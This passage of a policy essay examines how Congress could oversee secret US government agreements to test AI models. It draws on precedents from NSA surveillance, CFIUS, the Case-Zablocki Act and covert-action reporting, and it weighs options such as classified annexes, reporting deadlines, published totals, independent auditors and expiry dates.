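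But Congress was not choosing freely, because it faced expiring orders and companies that had already relied on the government's word. It also approved more than the original programme. Fiss explains in *Even in a Time of Terror* that the statutes of 2007 and 2008 allowed surveillance for foreign intelligence in general, while Bush's 2001 order had been a response to terrorism.

Most legislators also didn't know everything the NSA was doing. The bulk collection of telephone records stayed secret until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The government then argued that Congress had ratified the collection by renewing the Patriot Act provision it relied on. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument because many members of Congress and the whole public had been unaware of the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection less than a month later.

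Posner and Vermeule cite Lincoln's conduct in 1861 as the classic case of a president who acted first, sometimes illegally, and got approval from Congress afterwards. Lincoln expanded the army and blockaded Southern ports openly, so legislators could see most of what they were approving. The surveillance case, by contrast, suggests that a later vote adds much less legitimacy when legislators see only part of what they are approving and would find it very hard to undo.

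### How AI testing differs

The comparison is unfair to AI testing. FISA made unauthorised wiretapping a crime, whereas no federal law stops a developer from showing its model to CAISI. A developer that submits a model for testing mostly hands over its own property, so its consent counts for much more than that of the telephone companies, which handed over other people's conversations. The public has also known since 2024 that the American tests exist, while the wiretapping stayed secret for four years.

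Defence and intelligence contracts are a closer parallel. If an agency used a developer's model to search data about Americans, those Americans would have no say and might never find out. The developer could rely on the government's assurance that the use was lawful, much as the telephone companies did. This is one reason the exact wording of OpenAI's surveillance clause matters.

A later vote on AI testing could still repeat some of the mistakes of 2008. If Congress passed Senator Warner's July bill while the framework remained secret, members would be approving the idea of early access more than the programme that officials have run.

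Developers don't need immunity for taking part in the tests, because doing so breaks no law. But if a model passed a confidential government test and later caused a disaster, its developer would have reason to tell Congress that officials had examined the model and raised no objection, and to ask for protection from lawsuits. The telephone companies won that argument even though a statute had forbidden what they did. Congress would find it easier to decide now whether a government test should protect a developer in court than after a disaster, with a large company's survival at stake.

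## What oversight could work when some secrecy is needed?

Congress already lets officials keep some agreements and operations secret under terms set by law. A committee that screens foreign investment makes confidential deals with companies and publishes statistics about those deals. The State Department must send Congress the agreements that agencies make with foreign governments, and the president must notify congressional leaders of covert operations. None of these systems works very well, but each gives legislators more information than they now get about the AI agreements. A vote on every AI agreement would be too slow. The parts of the existing systems most worth copying are public rules, a short deadline for reporting each agreement, and an auditor who can see the secret material.

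### Foreign investment: secret agreements and public totals

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975, so it too began without a vote. In 2006, members of Congress learned from the press that CFIUS had approved a Dubai company's takeover of operations at several American ports. The company gave up those operations after an outcry, and the next year Congress passed a law that tightened the reviews and required fuller reports to Congress.

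Companies usually file voluntarily. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions under which the purchase can go ahead. A company might agree to keep some operations in the United States, accept a government-approved security officer, or submit to independent audits. If no conditions would be enough, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the purchase and must announce the decision publicly.

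CFIUS must by law keep companies' filings confidential, including the fact that they filed. It sends Congress a classified report every year and then publishes an unclassified version without company names, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). If it has recommended that the president block a purchase, it must tell Congress in the classified report and give a briefing on request.

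Outsiders can learn a fair amount from the public version. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 the year before, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a note by the law firm Pillsbury. CFIUS imposed five penalties in 2024, according to the National Law Review, and that August it announced a record $60 million fine against T-Mobile for breaking an agreement. It disclosed no fines for 2025, although inspectors had found breaches. Government shutdowns may explain part of the decline. Even people who haven't read the agreements can see that enforcement became weaker, or at least less public, and ask why.

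The totals don't show whether the agreements are effective. CFIUS negotiated for years with TikTok's Chinese owner without reaching terms that officials trusted, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to force a sale.

### The Case-Zablocki Act: a deadline that officials often miss

Around 1970, a Senate subcommittee discovered that presidents had made military aid and base agreements with other countries without telling Congress. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which requires the State Department to report such agreements. At first the act covered only binding agreements, and officials increasingly made non-binding ones. Since September 2023 it has also covered non-binding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy.

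An agency now has 15 days to give the State Department the text of an agreement. The department sends each month's texts to the leaders of both chambers and to the two foreign affairs committees, with a description of the legal authority for each agreement. It must publish most of the texts within 120 days of the agreements taking effect, but not those that contain classified information.

GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit ordered by Congress, found that the State Department reported 90 of 311 agreements late between October 2023 and March 2025, by a little over two months on average. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026), a former State Department treaty lawyer, plausibly argues that this happens because officials make careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting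 them is thankless. Congress cut off money for agreements that officials reported late in 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, but the problem came back.

The requirement to cite legal authority has also worked poorly. The department has used the same general statement about the president's power over foreign affairs for every non-binding agreement it has published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

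Two other features have worked better. The senior member of either party on either foreign affairs committee can bring a non-binding agreement under the act by writing to the secretary of state. In April 2025 the top Democrat on the Senate committee, then in the minority, used this power to ask for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had deported. The State Department sent the text the next month. Minority members seeking AI records have no comparable power they can rely on.

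Outsiders may also be able to enforce the duty to publish. The publisher of Lawfare sued in March 2026, alleging that the department had posted no binding agreement that took effect after June 2025. On 31 August a judge let the case proceed because the act entitles the public to the texts, so the publisher could claim an injury from not getting them. Some courts take a narrower view of such injuries, but if the ruling stands, a similar duty to publish AI agreements could give standing to people who now lack it.

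The act applies only to agreements with foreign parties, so it doesn't cover those with American developers. Its rules on non-binding agreements also exempt those made under military and intelligence powers. If Congress copied that exemption into an AI law, the law wouldn't cover the Pentagon's contracts or the NSA's programme.

### Covert action: written notice to a few leaders

The rules for covert action deal with much more sensitive secrets. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each operation in a written "finding", which can follow within 48 hours in an emergency. Except in such an emergency, a finding can't authorise something that has already happened. The president must normally report each finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts.

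In extraordinary circumstances the president can share a covert action finding with only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and renew them every 180 days or open the finding to the full committees. Meanwhile, the other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and get a general description of it. The president must also keep a record of who was told and when.

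Congress can't veto an operation under these rules, but members can object privately and later refuse to fund it. Private objections sometimes work. In 2004 *Time* reported that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, had objected to a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election, and that the White House scaled it back.

The worst failure came in 1986, when Ronald Reagan's administration hid its arms sales to Iran from Congress for most of the year. A president who gives the committees no advance notice must inform them "in a timely fashion". Congress has generally taken this to mean two days, but presidents have waited longer, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration*.

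The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes how critics also complain that leaders who receive these briefings can't take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to colleagues. Congress added the 180-day rule and the general description in 2010 to address some of these complaints. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted to let the committees decide who could be left out, but the Obama administration threatened a veto.

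### What similar rules would require for AI

The first step would be to publish the text of an agreement and put the dangerous details in a classified annex. For the early-access framework, the public part would cover how long officials may keep a model, what they may use it for and how they choose trusted partners. The annex would hold the test questions and the exact threshold. The 28 organisations that asked the White House to release the framework accepted this kind of division. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Splitting the agreement this way would satisfy much of Thompson's test for a justified secret, since voters could argue about the policy without seeing the details.

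Congress could also require officials to send each new agreement, with its annex and legal basis, to the relevant committees within 30 days. This would fill a gap, because the main federal bills put most of their reporting duties on developers. The requirement should cover defence contract clauses on surveillance and weapons. It should probably also cover requests to delay or withdraw a model, which have affected developers more than the signed agreements have. Officials could have 48 hours to put such a request in writing, as they do for an urgent covert operation. Under that rule, they would have had to explain the Fable request soon after making it.

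A third option is for CAISI and the NSA to publish annual figures, as CFIUS does. These would show how many models they tested, how many days they had with each, how many serious problems they found and how many of these the developers fixed before release. Senator Budd took a similar approach in his letter about CAISI's research, although he did not ask for these figures. CFIUS's totals identify nobody because it receives roughly 200 full notices a year, but there are only about six large AI developers, so people would quickly guess which one had released a model with a known flaw. Combining both agencies' results over a full year would reduce this problem but not remove it.

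The most developed proposals concern auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, CAISI would license the auditors who carry out yearly audits, and developers would have to give them enough access to company materials, according to Cybersecurity Dive. PolicyRisk notes that the full reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would have to rely on redacted versions. That seems a fair trade if it gets auditors better access. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026. In August, one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

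Those auditors would check companies, but someone also needs to check the officials. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards that the NSA uses to test models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the government, and the Defense Department would choose them, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at exposing favouritism. GAO would be better at exposing favouritism because it works for Congress. An agency's own inspector general could also help, but is easier to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice that the law required.

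### Would companies leave?

CFIUS's experience is only partly reassuring. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed in 2025 but refiled 51 of them. They abandoned a purchase in only seven cases, either because they rejected the security terms or because CFIUS could find none that would work. Companies stay in the process because the president can block a purchase whether or not they file, and because the government normally can't reopen one it has cleared.

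Officials can't offer AI developers the same bargain, because they have no general power to block a model and passing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe. Developers have other reasons to cooperate. Some want officials' help with security, and all have seen what happened to Fable. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 large technology companies were offering the administration ideas that would keep their federal contracts coming.

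Whether developers stay in these agreements depends a lot on what officials disclose. Google seems unlikely to stop working with CAISI just because the public could read how many days' notice it gives before a release. But it might well leave if CAISI published damaging results naming Google before the company had fixed the problem. Officials should therefore delay such results until the developer has had time for a fix, as is already normal for software flaws. A firm limit on how long the government can hold up a release would also make staying more attractive. Congress could remove the choice by making access compulsory, as Warner's July bill would, but that would be much harder to pass.

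### Would the reports leak?

If agreements were reported to legislative committees, some would leak, because more people would have them. But details have leaked under the present secrecy too, as Axios' account of the early-access framework shows. Committee reporting would add some risk to the risk that already exists when several companies have seen a document.

Congress has kept secrets much more dangerous than AI test results. Leaders of the intelligence committees knew about Osama bin Laden's suspected hiding place months before the raid in May 2011, and nobody leaked it. AI test results may be harder to protect because they have commercial value and some members of Congress own technology shares. It would make sense to keep detailed descriptions of unfixed flaws in a secure room and send the committees only a summary. Officials could reasonably withhold the test questions even from most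 members, who don't need them to judge whether the programme is fair.

### Would briefed legislators go quiet?

The most serious of the three objections is that leaders who share responsibility for a decision have less reason to criticise it later. When Congress set up the Gang of Eight in 1980, it hoped that consultation would "share the President's burden" in difficult decisions. Senator Rockefeller's handwritten letter about the wiretapping programme shows how little even an unhappy member could do alone.

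The less formal briefings provide weaker oversight. The intelligence committees' four senior members sometimes hear about sensitive activities other than covert action, with no written record or note-taking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). An AI law should prohibit this and require that members receive a document, can bring staff with security clearances and can record an objection. The restricted group should include both parties, and the other committee members should at least learn that a restricted agreement exists. Even with these rules, some members would stay silent out of loyalty to the president or because a developer employs many of their voters.

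Legislators need public totals and outside audits as well as briefings. If totals are published, a member who can't reveal a classified test can still ask in public why the number of tests halved.

### Should the agreements expire?

Reporting lets legislators know about an agreement but doesn't let them decide on it. The Cato Institute (2026) made this point about the Case-Zablocki Act, arguing that "transparency is not the same as consent". One remedy is a "report-and-wait" law, under which an agreement can't take effect until Congress has had it for a fixed time. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes one version in which the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and another in which it needs Congress's approval.

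The first version is very weak, because the president can veto the resolution. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. It passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. The second version would give Congress real control but would be unworkable for individual tests, since developers release models every few weeks.

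Congress could instead authorise the whole testing programme for about three years and then vote on whether to renew it. Expiry dates can force a decision. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in the week of 1 June 2015, in large part because the Patriot Act provision behind it was due to expire that day. Few current proposals would set an expiry date for AI agreements.

An expiry date also lets a few members of Congress block the renewal of a useful programme until their demands are met, as the short extensions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act show. If the authority lapsed, officials might carry on under the president's general powers, as they do now. An expiry date would work only if the law also barred them from doing so, but then a deadlock in Congress could stop the testing of dangerous models. A grace period of several months would reduce that risk.

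| Option | Main cost | Does it survive the objections? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text with a classified annex | Some disputes over what belongs in the annex | Yes, and officials could do it without a new law |
| Report to committees within 30 days | Paperwork and some risk of leaks | Yes, if lateness has consequences |
| Annual totals of tests and outcomes | People may guess which company had a problem | Yes, in broad categories |
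| Independent auditor with full access | Time, money and security clearances | Yes, for both companies and agencies |
| Programme that expires after three years | Testing could stop during a deadlock | Probably, with a grace period |
| Vote on each agreement | Long delays | No |

If Congress penalized late reporting of a testing agreement as it did for foreign agreements, by cutting off the agreement's funding, it would stop the testing and deprive the public of its benefits because of officials' mistake. Withholding part of the responsible office's administrative budget would be a better penalty.
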